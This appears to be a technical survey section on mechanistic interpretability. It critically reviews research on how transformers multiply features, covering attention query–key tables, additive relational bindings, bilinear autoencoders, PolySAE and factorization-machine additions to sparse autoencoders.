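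*Ambitious Mech Interp w/ Tensor-transformers on toy languages*, a project proposal, studies tensor-transformers on artificial sentences with nouns and verbs. The model's weights show which verbs tend to follow each name. For example, "sees" follows "alice" 70% of the time. The weights also show rules that depend on an earlier word, so that "beach" followed later by "big" predicts "at". Some of these rules appear as two negative entries whose product is positive, one in the part of attention that selects a token and one in the part that copies its content. These are patterns of word order, and the proposal doesn't test whether the model represents the same noun in different grammatical roles.

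The architecture is well suited to binding because the running sum of vⱼ ⊗ k₁ⱼ ⊗ k₂ⱼ in bilinear attention has the form of a TPR, with the value as the filler and the product of the two keys as the role. If the value at the token "square" encodes red and its keys encode the shape, a query for the square can retrieve red. In the two-layer language model, each head's queries and keys have 32 dimensions, so the roles have 32 × 32 = 1,024, which is enough in principle to separate all 512 tokens of a text. Exact unbinding is not guaranteed, because the query must be an outer product and the unbinding vector for a given role may not be one. Experiments with swapped bindings and withheld pairs could test whether training leads a head to use its keys as reusable roles.

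## Attention scores as products of two tokens' features

Ordinary softmax attention also multiplies the features of two tokens. It does this before the softmax, when it computes the score that sets how much information one token receives from another.

### From one score to a table of feature pairs

An attention head computes a query from the hidden state x_q of the current token and a key from the hidden state x_k of each token it can attend to. The attention score is their dot product:

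s = (W_Q x_q) · (W_K x_k) = x_qᵀW_QK x_k, where W_QK = W_QᵀW_K

The head divides each score by a constant before applying softmax. Because x_q and x_k are different vectors, the antisymmetric part of W_QK affects the score, unlike in a quadratic form.

Now write both hidden states as sums of dictionary features, x_q ≈ Σᵢ aᵢvᵢ and x_k ≈ Σⱼ bⱼvⱼ. Then

s ≈ Σᵢⱼ aᵢbⱼtᵢⱼ, where tᵢⱼ = vᵢᵀW_QK vⱼ

The numbers tᵢⱼ form a table with a row for each query feature and a column for each key feature. They depend only on the weights and the dictionary.

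Few of these entries are exactly zero, because W_QK has at most as many independent directions as the head has dimensions (64 in GPT-2 small), and thousands of features share them. Many models also rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on their positions in the text, so there is a separate table for every distance between two tokens.

Part of the score also has no effect on attention, because softmax ignores any amount added equally to every key's score. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) splits each query and key into an average and a part specific to the token, so the score becomes a sum of four terms. Without position effects, the two terms that contain the average key cancel in the softmax. The term that combines the average query with the specific part of the key shows which tokens the head favours regardless of the query. Only the term with both specific parts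 depends on how a particular query and key match. In one example text, a single pair of features interacted much more strongly than any other.

### Retrieving the shape of the red object

Suppose a model reads "a red square and a blue circle" and then a question about the shape of the red object. Earlier attention heads have copied each colour to its noun, so the hidden state at "square" is v_red + v_square and the one at "circle" is v_blue + v_circle. The last token of the question has two features, "question about red" and "answer is a shape". One head has this table:

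| Query feature | Red | Blue | Square | Circle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question about red | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Question about blue | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Answer is a shape | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

With every feature at strength 1, the score is 4 + 1 = 5 for "square" and 0 + 1 = 1 for "circle". If these are the only tokens, softmax gives them weights of 98% and 2%. The head's value matrix passes on shapes and discards colours, so the output is 0.98 v_square + 0.02 v_circle. If we swap the colours, "circle" scores 5 and the output is mostly v_circle.

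Both hidden states are plain sums, which is enough here because each object has its own token. The only products are between a query feature and a key feature.

### Learning a sparse table

As in a bilinear layer, a large entry in the table matters only if its two features occur together, and at sufficient strength. In *Decomposing the QK circuit with Bilinear Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Wynroe and Sharkey, 2024), an early attempt to find the entries that matter, training has two stages:

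1. Train one sparse dictionary to produce the queries of a layer and another to produce its keys. The main loss compares the resulting attention pattern with the real one, so the dictionaries can ignore anything that doesn't affect attention. Two further losses replace only the queries or only the keys. Without them, both dictionaries could learn rotated vectors that give the same scores.
2. Compute the table for every head from the two dictionaries, then train a mask that removes as many entries as possible while preserving the attention pattern.

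Wynroe and Sharkey applied this to three layers of GPT-2 small, with 2,400 features in each dictionary and 12 heads per layer. The full table for a layer has 69 million entries, and the mask removed over 99.9% of them, leaving 25,000 to 51,000. The 99.9% figure exaggerates the sparsity because most of the features never activated after training. Among the 144 to 270 query features and 256 to 524 key features still in use, the mask removed 80–90% of the entries.

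The model's predictions hardly changed when the reconstructed attention patterns replaced the real ones. This is a fairly weak test, since removing the real patterns did less damage than removing other parts of the model. A better sign is that when Wynroe and Sharkey trained dictionaries to reproduce the queries and keys themselves, they needed about 16,000 features to get similar attention patterns. Much of the variation in queries and keys seems to have no effect on where a head attends.

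Some of the surviving pairs made sense, but many others were hard to interpret. One pair linked months to numbers that could be days of the month. In layer 10, a key feature for names had strong entries with a query feature for prepositions and conjunctions and with another for titles that precede a name. The preposition feature was the most active partner in two heads with opposite functions, one that copies names to the output and one that suppresses them. The table therefore explains where a head attends but not what it does with the information.

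### Attributing a score to feature pairs

*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (2025) applied the expansion to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku without learning a mask. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues trained an SAE on the hidden states of each layer. For a given prompt, they multiplied out the attention score and ranked the terms by size. They included the bias and the SAE's reconstruction error on each side, so the terms add up to the exact score.

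To choose which heads to examine, they also computed how much each head contributes to the link between a source feature s and a later feature t:

aₛaₜ(vₜᵀO_hV_hvₛ) × (attention weight of head h)

V_h and O_h are the head's value and output matrices. This number measures what the head carries, and the query–key terms explain why it attended to that token.

In one prompt, the narrator mentions visiting Aunt Sally, and the text ends after a second "Aunt". The heads that carried "Sally" forward combined a general preference for names with a specific match for names of aunts and uncles. When Kamath and colleagues removed the aunt-or-uncle feature from the keys of the relevant heads, the model predicted common aunt names instead of "Sally". To get this result, they had to change roughly 3–10% of all heads, apparently because other heads compensated. When they froze the other heads' attention,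 changing fewer than half as many heads was enough.

A version with "Aunt Mary Sue" contained two independent matches. A query feature for "Mary" matched a key feature for the token after "Mary", and a query feature for names of aunts and uncles matched the same feature on the key side. The cross terms between the two matches were weak. The pattern therefore has rank at least 2, so one query direction and one key direction cannot describe it.

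Some terms in the attention score hardly depend on the query. In a multiple-choice question, the keys of the correct option carried a "correct answer" feature, which interacted with both the constant query-side bias and query features that detect the format. The heads therefore generally tend to attend to correct answers, and this tendency is stronger when the prompt requires one.

A yes-or-no question about whether a banana is yellow gave the clearest example of multiplication. In one set of heads, "yellow" in the query and "banana" in the key interacted to raise the score, while "red" and "banana" interacted to lower it. Another set had the opposite signs. Adding a "red" feature and reducing a "yellow" one in the queries of these heads changed the answer from yes to no. The same heads also distinguished correct sums from incorrect ones.

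This resembles (red − blue) × (square − circle), whose sign shows whether two properties match. But the match between bananas and yellow is stored in the weights, while a text about a red banana would require the model to bind "red" to "banana" in context. Kamath and colleagues list entity binding as future work. They also note that a token's score only partly explains its attention, because softmax makes attention depend on all the other tokens' scores too, and they have no automatic way to find the terms that lower those scores.

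Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) turn such interactions into readable rules in *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*. Each rule describes one feature followed later by another, an ordered pattern like those Pearce and colleagues found for quotation marks. The rule's weight raises or lowers the likelihood of an output feature.

### A match is not always a grammatical relation

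Researchers can also build a table from the weights, without an SAE. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split the weight matrices of a four-layer, 67-million-parameter language model into simple parts. Each part is an outer product of two vectors, one that reads from the hidden state and one that writes to the queries or keys. Training favours splits in which researchers can remove most parts on any given input without changing the model's output. An attention score is then a sum over pairs of query and key parts, where each term includes the rotation for position.

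One pair was active on almost every token and interacted most strongly at short distances. Removing its query part greatly reduced attention to recent tokens in several heads, so a table for a single head would have shown only part of this mechanism.

Another pair joined linking verbs such as "is" and "seems" in the query to "it" in the key. The query part responded to most linking verbs, but usually mattered only when a word such as "it" or "there" came before the verb. Bushnaq and colleagues call this conjunction across two tokens an "it + copula verb" detector. But it also matched verbs with an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence, because the score depended on both words being present, not on "it" being the subject of the verb. A large entry in a query–key table therefore may not show how two words are grammatically related.

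### Contrastive covariances

Researchers who already know which relation they want to study can look for it directly in the queries and keys. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, do this without an SAE or any other training:

1. For each query q, choose a key k⁺ that matches it in the feature of interest and a key k⁻ that doesn't. Keep everything else the same on average.
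2. Average the outer products qk⁺ᵀ and qk⁻ᵀ over many examples, and subtract the second average from the first to get ΔC.
3. Take the SVD, ΔC = UΣVᵀ. The main columns of U show where the feature lies in the queries, and those of V show where it lies in the keys.

They derived the method for a small retrieval task. Every item has two hidden codes, z₁ and z₂, each a list of random +1s and −1s, and a label. The query contains the codes of one item, and a single attention head has to find that item and return its label. Ignoring noise, and assuming that keys leave out the label,

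q = W_Q(B₁z₁ + B₂z₂) and k = W_K(A₁z₁′ + A₂z₂′)

where the primes mark the codes of the item behind the key. If k⁺ and k⁻ differ only in the first code, everything that involves the second cancels:

ΔC = W_QB₁(E[z₁z₁ᵀ] − E[z₁z₁′ᵀ])A₁ᵀW_Kᵀ

Here E stands for an average, and the second average is over the keys that don't match. For random signs, the bracket is a multiple of the identity matrix, so the rank of ΔC equals the length of the first code if the head has enough dimensions.

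In trained heads with 8 or 16 dimensions, the method recovered the length of both codes whenever the codes together had fewer dimensions than the head. Otherwise, the codes overlapped and the estimates became unreliable. Swapping two keys' coordinates in both recovered subspaces moved all the attention from one item to the other.

Lee and colleagues then studied how Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-4B find an object's box in a list of nine object–box pairs. They used nine Llama heads that attended to the correct box at least 30% of the time, where chance is 11%. ΔC usually had rank 2 or 3 for the pair's position in the list (its "order-ID"), and its rank was 9 or 10 for the object's identity. Position and identity correspond to the positional and lexical mechanisms that Gur-Arieh and colleagues described. Nine positions in two or three dimensions must overlap, which may help explain why the positional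 signal spreads to neighbouring pairs in long lists.

Exchanging the keys' coordinates in one subspace moved some of the attention to another box. Exchanging them in both subspaces moved most of it, while doing the same in random subspaces of equal size had almost no effect. This is good evidence for the kind of retrieval in the red-square example, since the key at a box's label contains information about the object inside, and the query contains information about the object being asked about.

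Because the score is linear in the query, it also splits into an order part, a lexical part and a remainder. In Lee and colleagues' example, the order part partly favours a wrong box, an error that the final attention weights could hide. The split is not unique if the subspaces overlap, because the overlap counts towards whichever feature comes first. The experimenter must also define a match in advance, and the network may not divide its features in the same way.

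### An additive address and a separate payload

These methods explain how a query matches a key, but not how the network constructs the vector from which the key is computed. *Additive Relational Bindings in Transformers*, listed for ICML 2026, traces both steps in a two-layer transformer without MLPs. *Investigating Relational Composition*, an undated project write-up that appears to describe the same experiments, gives the details.

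Each prompt lists five to eight facts in the form "entity, relation, second entity", with a comma after each fact. It then gives a relation followed by an entity, and the model has to return the matching second entity. This reverses the order used in the facts, so the model can't answer by continuing a repeated sequence. After training on 16 million examples, the model answered every test question correctly.

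In the first layer, one head writes an address at each comma, which encodes the first entity and the relation. The other head writes the payload, the second entity that the model will need to return. To see how the address is built, the researchers averaged it for each of 1,000 entity–relation pairs and fitted a sum:

address(E, R) ≈ μ + u_E + v_R

Here μ is the same for every pair, u_E depends only on the entity, and v_R depends only on the relation. The sum explained 99.8% of the variance between pairs, so products of entity and relation features can account for at most 0.2%.

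The second layer compares the query at the question mark with the key at each comma. In both heads, the correct comma scored highest in every test prompt, by an average margin of about 103. With the usual scaling, that margin favours the correct fact over its nearest rival by roughly 9,000 to 1.

The researchers also copied an address that matched the question onto the wrong fact, which made the model's output uncertain between the two answers. When they corrupted the original address as well, the model retrieved the wrong fact's payload, and the difference between the two answers' scores went from −24.5 to +24.5. The address therefore controls which payload the model retrieves.

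An additive address is enough because softmax turns sums into products. Suppose the question is where Alice lives, and the stored facts are that Alice lives in Paris, Alice works in Rome and Bob lives in Oslo. If a matching entity adds 5 to the score and a matching relation adds another 5, the facts score 10, 5 and 5. Softmax exponentiates each score, and e¹⁰ = e⁵ × e⁵, so Paris receives about 99% of the attention even though its stored vector contains no product of "Alice" and "lives in".

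### What the sparse autoencoders missed

The researchers trained SAEs with 1,024 latents on the address head's output and on the full hidden state after the first layer. Both SAEs reconstructed their inputs almost perfectly, and the model kept its full accuracy when it used the reconstructions. For each entity, relation or pair, the researchers found the latent that identified it best. They scored the match with F1, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for a perfect latent.

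| Location | What the latent should identify | Average best F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Address head | First entity | 0.585 |
| Address head | Relation | 0.778 |
| Full hidden state | Payload | 0.958 |
| Full hidden state | Entity–relation pair | 0.195 |

Linear probes identified the entity–relation pair with 100% accuracy at both locations. The abstract describes the address as a representation the model uses but the SAE doesn't cleanly expose.

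The lowest score is weaker evidence for this than it looks. If the 1,000 pairs combine 100 entities with 10 relations, as the numbers suggest, a perfect latent for "Alice" would be active on all ten of Alice's pairs. If used to detect just one of those pairs, it would have perfect recall but only 10% precision, for an F1 of 0.18. A dictionary that separated entities from relations perfectly would therefore score about as badly as the real one. The SAE on the hidden state also had too few latents for 1,000 pairs and 100 payloads. The probe's success doesn't show that pairs are features either, since a probe can identify a pair by adding its evidence for the entity to its evidence for the relation.

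The scores of 0.585 and 0.778 are better evidence that the SAE missed something. The address has two simple parts, and the dictionary was large enough to give every entity and every relation its own latent, but the SAE didn't recover them cleanly.

F1 also misses information carried by how strongly a latent is active, because it only checks whether the latent is on or off. *Order by Scale* describes another attention-only toy model, which stores the order of two items as a weighted sum, where the relative sizes of the weights show which came first. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Learn Graded Latents for Relational Composition* describes SAEs trained on that model, with latents whose activation values correspond to different orders. These values are the kind of strength tag that made products useful in the earlier table of coloured shapes.

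### When storage is additive and retrieval is multiplicative

If a network stores facts this way, a product model of the stored vector can fit well and still be wrong. Take a TPR with the entity as the filler and the relation as the role, and let f = (1, u_E) and r = (1, v_R). Their outer product contains u_E, v_R and all the products between them. The linear map W can keep u_E and v_R and ignore the products, so the TPR fits an additive address perfectly. It would also predict the address of an unseen entity–relation pair, because u_E is the same for every relation and v_R is the same for every entity. The held-out test can therefore rule out an unrelated vector for each pair, but it can't distinguish additive storage from multiplicative storage. The direct check is to fit a sum first and then measure how much adding the products improves the fit.

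A nearly additive address is expected from the toy model's architecture. The first layer has no MLP, so apart from normalisation, each head can only add up linear functions of the tokens it attends to. Products could enter the address only if the attention weights changed with the entity and relation. A language model with MLPs could multiply features within a token, so the toy result doesn't show that larger models tend to use sums rather than products.

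The evidence from language models is less direct, but it supports the same conclusion. The binding ID experiments moved tags between tokens by addition. Dai and colleagues also tested how Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B use their grid of entities and relations. The prompt gave one person and a matching city as an example, then named another person, without saying whether the relation was birthplace or residence. The final token seemed to take the relation from the example and the entity from the new name, then retrieve the attribute indexed by that pair. Together with the effect of shifting hidden states along the grid, this supports a lookup by matching, although Dai and colleagues did not measure how much of the stored vector a pure sum explains.

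Additive addresses work only when each fact has its own token. A sentence embedding that used them would have the same ambiguity as the coloured shapes, so it would also need something like products or separate directions for each role.

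## Autoencoders with multiplicative terms

Researchers can also build products into the autoencoder they train on a network's activations. The idea comes from image models. Tenenbaum and Freeman (2000), in *Separating Style and Content with Bilinear Models*, described data such as printed letters as a product of content (the letter) and style (the font). Their models could extend a font to letters they hadn't seen in it. Grimes and Rao (2005), in *Bilinear Sparse Coding for Invariant Vision*, added sparsity and modelled a small image patch z as

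z = Σᵢⱼ wᵢⱼxᵢyⱼ

Here x lists the features in the patch, y describes how far the patch has shifted, and each wᵢⱼ is a basis image. During training, all shifted copies of a patch had to share the same x, so training used information about which images had the same content. Ten entries of y were enough to describe 49 shifts.

Content and style have separate lists of coefficients, as fillers and roles do. But every feature in the patch has the same y, so the model can't describe one edge moving left while another moves right. Grimes and Rao proposed giving each feature i its own vector yⁱ, which turns the model into a TPR with features as fillers and their shifts as roles. They reported only preliminary results for this version.

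Recent autoencoders for language models don't have a separate list for roles, and they differ in where they introduce the product. *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders* (Dooms and Gauderis, 2025) puts it in the encoder, PolySAE (Koromilas and colleagues) puts it in the decoder, and *Feature Integration Spaces* (Claflin, 2026) adds it in a separate path beside the decoder.

### Latents that multiply directions of the hidden state

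In a bilinear autoencoder, latent j is the product of two weighted sums of the hidden state:

fⱼ = (lⱼ · x)(rⱼ · x)

This is the same calculation as one hidden unit of a bilinear layer, so the latent can be negative and has the same value for x and −x.

The autoencoder doesn't try to rebuild x itself. Its target is the matrix xxᵀ, which contains the product of every pair of entries. Let X be this matrix flattened into one long vector, and let row j of B be the flattened matrix lⱼrⱼᵀ. Then

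f = BX and X̂ = Bᵀf

Both steps are linear in X, so this is a linear autoencoder for products. A hidden state with 1,024 entries has 524,800 distinct pairwise products, including squares, so 16,384 latents are too few to copy each one.

Training never has to compute X, because the squared error expands to

‖X̂ − X‖² = fᵀKf − 2f · f + ‖x‖⁴, where Kⱼₖ = (lⱼ · lₖ)(rⱼ · rₖ)

Dooms and Gauderis scale every hidden state to length 1, so the last term is constant.

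They add a penalty on the density of each latent, which they measure over the n tokens in a batch:

density = (‖f‖₁ / ‖f‖₂ − 1) / (√n − 1)

The numerator is the sum of the latent's absolute activations divided by the square root of the sum of their squares, minus 1. The density is 0 if the latent is active on one token and 1 if it is equally active on all of them. A latent with equal activations on 4 tokens out of 100 has a density of (2 − 1)/(10 − 1), or about 0.11. Halving every activation doesn't change the density, so the penalty doesn't push latents towards zero.

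### How well products of entries can be rebuilt

Dooms and Gauderis trained their autoencoders on layer 18 of Qwen3-0.6B. Increasing the penalty lowered the average density from 0.6 to 0.2 without making the reconstruction worse. About 2% of the latents stayed dense even under the strongest penalty.

Comparing these results with an ordinary SAE requires converting the SAE's error. If an SAE reconstructs x with squared error s, the outer product of its reconstruction with itself differs from xxᵀ by about 2s − ½s². After this conversion, the bilinear autoencoders had lower error at most layers than an SAE with 50 active latents per token.

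The comparison still favours the bilinear autoencoders, because they were the only ones trained to reconstruct products. They also have no cutoff, so thousands of latents can contribute to each reconstruction. When Dooms and Gauderis kept only the k largest latents, they needed k above 500 for competitive results.

The output is also difficult to put back into the language model. X̂ usually isn't the outer product of any vector with itself, and even a perfect copy of xxᵀ leaves the sign of x undetermined. The experiments therefore don't show how much of the model's behaviour the reconstruction preserves.

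### Circles, clusters and other shapes

The main purpose of these autoencoders is to find manifolds, which are curves, surfaces and other shapes that hidden states form within a few dimensions. For this, Dooms and Gauderis inserted a matrix D that squeezes the latents through a smaller space:

X̂ = BᵀDᵀDBX

Latents with strong links in DᵀD tend to work together in the reconstruction. The researchers combined groups of up to ten such latents into one quadratic form, took its three most important eigenvectors, and plotted hidden states along them. The weights alone determine these directions. Because the projection is linear, it can't bend a straight arrangement into a curve.

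Dooms and Gauderis inspected about 50 candidates and chose the most interesting for their figures. The first digits of years formed a circle in one plot, and different uses of "new" formed a triangle in another. Roughly half of the candidates showed some nonlinear structure. An uncurated latent combined words such as "world" and "global" with words such as "believe" and "think", apparently only because the two groups shared a subspace.

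In a larger study, *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026), Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues built the grouping into the latents. Each latent is a quadratic form xᵀWᵢx, and three versions of the autoencoder restrict Wᵢ to different degrees. The researchers compared the three versions on every second layer of Qwen3.5-0.8B.

| Version | What Wᵢ can be | Reconstruction error | Dimensions per latent |
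|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic | A single product | Highest | One or two |
| Composite | A sparse mixture of shared products | Middle | Five capture most latents well |
| Quadratic | Any mixture of shared products | Lowest | Nearly all |

Some of this ordering follows from the design, since the quadratic version can imitate the composite one. The last column is more informative because it shows that low-dimensional latents appeared only when training forced the mixtures to be sparse. The number of dimensions therefore depends partly on the autoencoder, not just the language model.

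The composite latents included clusters and smooth transitions as well as lines. One latent arranged uses of "drug" between coffee, smoking and alcohol. Another had opposite signs for "in" before a time and "in" before a place.

Dooms and colleagues also argue on theoretical grounds that quadratic latents should be selective, because for a random x of length 1, (w · x)² exceeds a threshold τ far less often than w · x does. The difference arises because they use the same τ for a number and its square. With the threshold τ² for the square, the quadratic latent selects exactly the inputs that the linear one selects, plus their negatives.

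When Dooms and colleagues varied only the sparsity penalty, the autoencoders' overall reconstruction maps were more than 90% similar for comparable penalties, but individual latents matched only 15–50%. The high overall similarity is unsurprising because, without the sparsity penalty, a linear autoencoder with tied weights is trained to find the subspace that contains most of the data, much as principal component analysis does. Many sets of latents can describe the same subspace.

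Neither study tests binding, that is, how two features belong together. A circle of years shows only how one feature takes different values. Like a hidden unit of a bilinear layer, a quadratic latent could detect a pairing from tagged features, but testing this would require scenes or sentences with swapped bindings. Neither study intervenes on these latents to test whether the language model uses them, and both leave this to later work.

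### PolySAE's decoder

PolySAE computes its latents z exactly as an ordinary SAE does. Its decoder first forms a set of weighted sums, p = Uᵀz, and then adds their squares and cubes:

x̂ = b_dec + C₁p + λ₂C₂p² + λ₃C₃p³

The powers apply to each entry of p separately. The linear term uses all the entries (768 for GPT-2 small), but the other two terms use only the first 64 (128 for the larger models). The strengths λ₂ and λ₃ are learned during training.

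Expanding the squares gives the contribution of two different latents i and j:

2λ₂zᵢzⱼ Σₖ uᵢₖuⱼₖcₖ

where cₖ is column k of C₂. The sum over k is the pair's own output direction. GPT-2 small has 16,384 latents and therefore about 134 million pairs, but all their directions must fit into 64 dimensions. The squares also contain terms in zᵢ², which change how a single latent contributes as it gets stronger. An improvement from the quadratic term doesn't have to come from pairs at all.

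The decoder has a further restriction that Koromilas and colleagues don't discuss. In all four models they study, p has as many entries as the hidden state, so C₁ is a square matrix. If C₁ is invertible, as almost all square matrices are, p can be recovered from the linear reconstruction y = C₁p:

p = C₁⁻¹y

The quadratic and cubic terms are then a fixed function of y, so PolySAE is equivalent to an ordinary linear decoder followed by a polynomial correction of its output. Two latents with the same dictionary vector must interact with every other latent in the same way. Because PolySAE's products depend only on directions in the reconstructed hidden state, it differs less from bilinear autoencoders than Koromilas and colleagues' description suggests. They say that PolySAE models interactions between learned features, while bilinear autoencoders multiply entries of the hidden state.

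### Reconstruction and probing

Koromilas and colleagues compared PolySAE with an ordinary SAE on four language models, using three ways of enforcing sparsity (TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka). Adding products to the decoder mostly didn't reduce the reconstruction error, although it should have if the hidden states contained many products that a linear decoder misses. With TopK, the error rose from 0.52 to 0.55 on GPT-2 small and from 1.59 to 1.65 on Gemma-2-2B. With Matryoshka, the error fell slightly for three of the four models. Replacing the hidden states with reconstructions from either decoder affected the language models' predictions about equally.

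PolySAE's gains came in probing. For each of six text-classification datasets, the researchers picked the latent whose average activation best separated the classes and trained a classifier on it. PolySAE's mean F1 was about 8 points higher, averaged over all models and methods. They also reported how much F1 increased when the classifier could use five latents instead of one, so the advantage can be compared in both settings. Each cell gives PolySAE's advantage in points with one latent, then with five.

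| Model | TopK | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 10.8, 2.4 | 12.3, 5.2 | 12.0, 4.6 |
| Pythia-410M | 5.8, 5.4 | 12.3, 11.4 | 10.4, 10.1 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 6.0, 2.4 | 11.8, 12.7 | 7.7, 10.9 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.7, −7.0 | 4.6, 4.8 | 4.7, 3.2 |

On GPT-2 small, more than half of the advantage disappears with five latents instead of one, so PolySAE seems to concentrate in one latent information that an ordinary SAE spreads over several. On Gemma-2-2B, the largest model, the advantage is small even with one latent, and results vary by dataset. With BatchTopK, for example, F1 rose from 68 to 93 for identifying languages but fell from 71 to 56 for classifying the sentiment of Amazon reviews.

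Koromilas and colleagues also report that the Wasserstein distances between the activation distributions of different classes were 2 to 10 times larger in PolySAE. These distances double when all activations double, so the comparison is hard to interpret unless both autoencoders' activations are on the same scale.

It isn't clear that the products cause the probing gains. The probes take z as input, which contains no products, so the new decoder can help only by changing what the encoder learns. In the ablations on GPT-2 small, a polynomial decoder without the low-rank restriction had an F1 of 76.0, compared with 67.1 for the ordinary SAE. Making the decoder low-rank cut its parameters from 37.7 to 13.3 million and lowered F1 to 75.0. Requiring the columns of U to be orthonormal then raised it to 77.9. The ablations don't include the same factored decoder with λ₂ and λ₃ fixed at zero. This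 would be an ordinary linear SAE in a different parameterisation, and would show how much of the gain comes from easier training.

### What the interactions represent

To show that PolySAE's interactions don't just reflect which features appear together, Koromilas and colleagues computed the strength of each pair's interaction from the decoder weights. This strength had a correlation of only 0.06 with how often the two latents were active together. For the ordinary SAE, they instead used the covariance of the two latents' activations, which had a correlation of 0.82 with co-occurrence.

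These two numbers measure different things. Covariance measures how activations occur together, so a high correlation is almost guaranteed. Decoder weights don't have to track frequency, and random weights would probably also have a correlation near zero. A fairer comparison would use a quantity computed from the ordinary SAE's weights, such as the similarity of two dictionary vectors. The researchers are particularly interested in strong pairs that rarely occur together, but those pairs have the least training data.

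Of roughly 50 million pairs among the 10,000 most active latents, 292,361 had a non-negligible interaction strength. The researchers then had GPT-4o-mini rate 70,000 of these interactions, and 8,550, or 12%, scored above 0.9 out of 1. They conclude that PolySAE adds at least 8,550 compositional concepts to its linear dictionary.

The ratings don't support that conclusion because the rating prompt contains no information about what the product adds to the hidden state. The prompt lists the words that most activate each of the two latents, gives example sentences in which both are active, and requests a rating of how well the sentences match the combined concept. Two clearly labelled latents could score highly even if their interaction did nothing. Ratings for pairs with negligible interactions, or for pairs from an ordinary SAE, would provide a baseline.

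The examples are mostly compounds and fixed phrases. The coffee and star latents are both active at "Starbucks", a surgery latent combines with one for transgender topics at "gender reassignment surgery", and a latent for the ending "-ers" combines with one for administration at "Administrators". Each whole means something more specific than its parts. These are conjunctions rather than bindings, because "Starbucks" involves no second object that the coffee could belong to instead.

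Koromilas and colleagues cite Smolensky's tensor product representations as a precedent for this kind of combination. Those representations treat the filler and the role differently, while PolySAE applies the same weighted sums to both latents. If "houseboat" and "boathouse" activated the same two latents by the same amounts, the decoder would therefore produce the same vector for both words.

Cubic terms have the same symmetry. They add a third latent to the conjunction, as in "Investing.com", where latents for "-ing", the stock market and investment are active together. This can narrow down a meaning, but it doesn't indicate which latent modifies which.

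### Steering with a sum

The causal evidence comes from GPT-2 small. Koromilas and colleagues chose 27 concepts from their examples and wrote 12 prompts for each. While the model generated text, they added the vector

α(dᵢ + dⱼ)

to its hidden states at layer 8, where dᵢ and dⱼ are the linear dictionary vectors of the two latents. For example, adding the vectors for "Canada" and "oil" made the model complete a sentence about a controversial cross-border pipeline with "Keystone XL". Without steering it wrote "Trans-Pacific Partnership", and with the ordinary SAE's vectors it wrote "Trans Mountain pipeline".

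Steering moved the target word up the model's ranking for 230 of the 324 prompts and down for 3. PolySAE's vectors did better on average than the ordinary SAE's for 21 of the 27 concepts. The choice of concepts favoured PolySAE, because they came from pairs that its own interactions had highlighted.

A more basic problem is that the steering vector is the sum of two ordinary dictionary vectors and contains no product. Such a sum is supposed to be inadequate for "Starbucks". The results show that PolySAE's linear directions are useful for steering and that GPT-2 can get from "Canada" plus "oil" to "Keystone", perhaps by combining them in its later layers. To test the learned interaction, one would steer with the pair's own output direction, Σₖ uᵢₖuⱼₖcₖ, and compare the effect with that of the sum and that of an unrelated pair's direction.

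### Claflin's identity and integration features

Claflin proposes that a network stores two kinds of information in the same hidden state: which features are present, and how they combine. For example, "surprise" with "birthday" suggests joy, while "surprise" with "diagnosis" suggests anxiety. The model has an SAE for the first kind and a neural factorization machine for the second. The factorization machine takes the SAE's latents and has a linear part, Wz, and a part that multiplies pairs:

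½[(Σᵢ zᵢvᵢ)² − Σᵢ (zᵢvᵢ)²] = Σᵢ<ⱼ zᵢzⱼ(vᵢ ⊙ vⱼ)

Each latent has a learned vector vᵢ with 300 entries, and squaring is elementwise. Subtracting the second sum removes the zᵢ² terms, so unlike PolySAE's quadratic term, this one contains only products of different latents. A small network then maps the result to the hidden state.

The experiments use the middle layer of OpenLLaMA-3B and 50,000 latents. In the first version, Claflin trained the SAE and then trained the factorization machine to predict the SAE's error. This reduced the error by 23%, from 0.367 to 0.281, but the linear part made up 95.5% of the correction and the products only 4.5%. In the second version, Claflin trained all the parts together on 5 million tokens. The error was 0.162, about 41% lower than the 0.275 for an SAE alone.

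Most of this improvement has little to do with combining features. The SAE's decoder already computes Dz, and adding Wz gives (D + W)z, which is another linear decoder. If both parts use the same latents, as the equations indicate, the linear part can't represent anything that a better-trained SAE couldn't. The comparison in the first version also put the SAE at a disadvantage by limiting it to its 250 largest latents. The SAE's reported error after ordinary training was 0.136, lower than that of either combined model, although the measurements may not be directly comparable.

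Claflin also measured how much each part of the joint model moved the language model's predictions back towards normal. Both measures below are percentage reductions relative to the SAE alone.

| Parts added to the SAE | KL divergence | Cross-entropy loss |
|---|---|---|
| Linear part | 50.9% | 25.7% |
| Products | 8.6% | 4.2% |
| Both | 51.9% | 26.2% |

Claflin emphasises that the products alone achieve about a sixth of the total KL improvement with only 3% of the parameters. But they add just one percentage point once the linear part is present, so the linear part can correct nearly everything they correct.

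The joint model's latents fell into two groups, one with small weight vectors and one with larger ones, whereas an ordinary SAE had a single group. Claflin interprets the latents with small weight vectors as specialists in integration, because a larger share of their total weight went to the factorization machine. The correlation between a latent's squared norm and this share was −0.987. However, the share is calculated partly from the size of the latent's SAE weights, so latents with small SAE weights automatically tend to have a large share. The correlation is therefore little evidence of what the two groups do, although their existence is still an interesting result.

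In a final experiment, Claflin looked for individual integration features by training a second SAE, with 7,500 latents, on the factorization machine's internal vectors. One latent responded strongly to differences in formality and emotion between texts. Changing its activation affected the scores of four groups of words (formal or informal, emotional or neutral) in a way that wasn't simply the sum of a formality effect and an emotion effect (F = 5.06, p = 0.027). Changing the linear part or a control latent produced no such interaction.

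This is modest evidence for a product of features. The latent was selected from thousands for its sensitivity to the same two properties, and the reported interaction effects were below 0.001. The statistical test also concerns groups of output words, not combinations of input features, so a single direction that promoted only informal emotional words, such as "totally", would produce the same kind of interaction without multiplying any features.

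The integration features were also hard to interpret in the usual way. The tokens that activated them most were often closing brackets or words such as "that", with no obvious connection to the features they were supposed to combine.

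## Jacobians between features and sparse first-order maps

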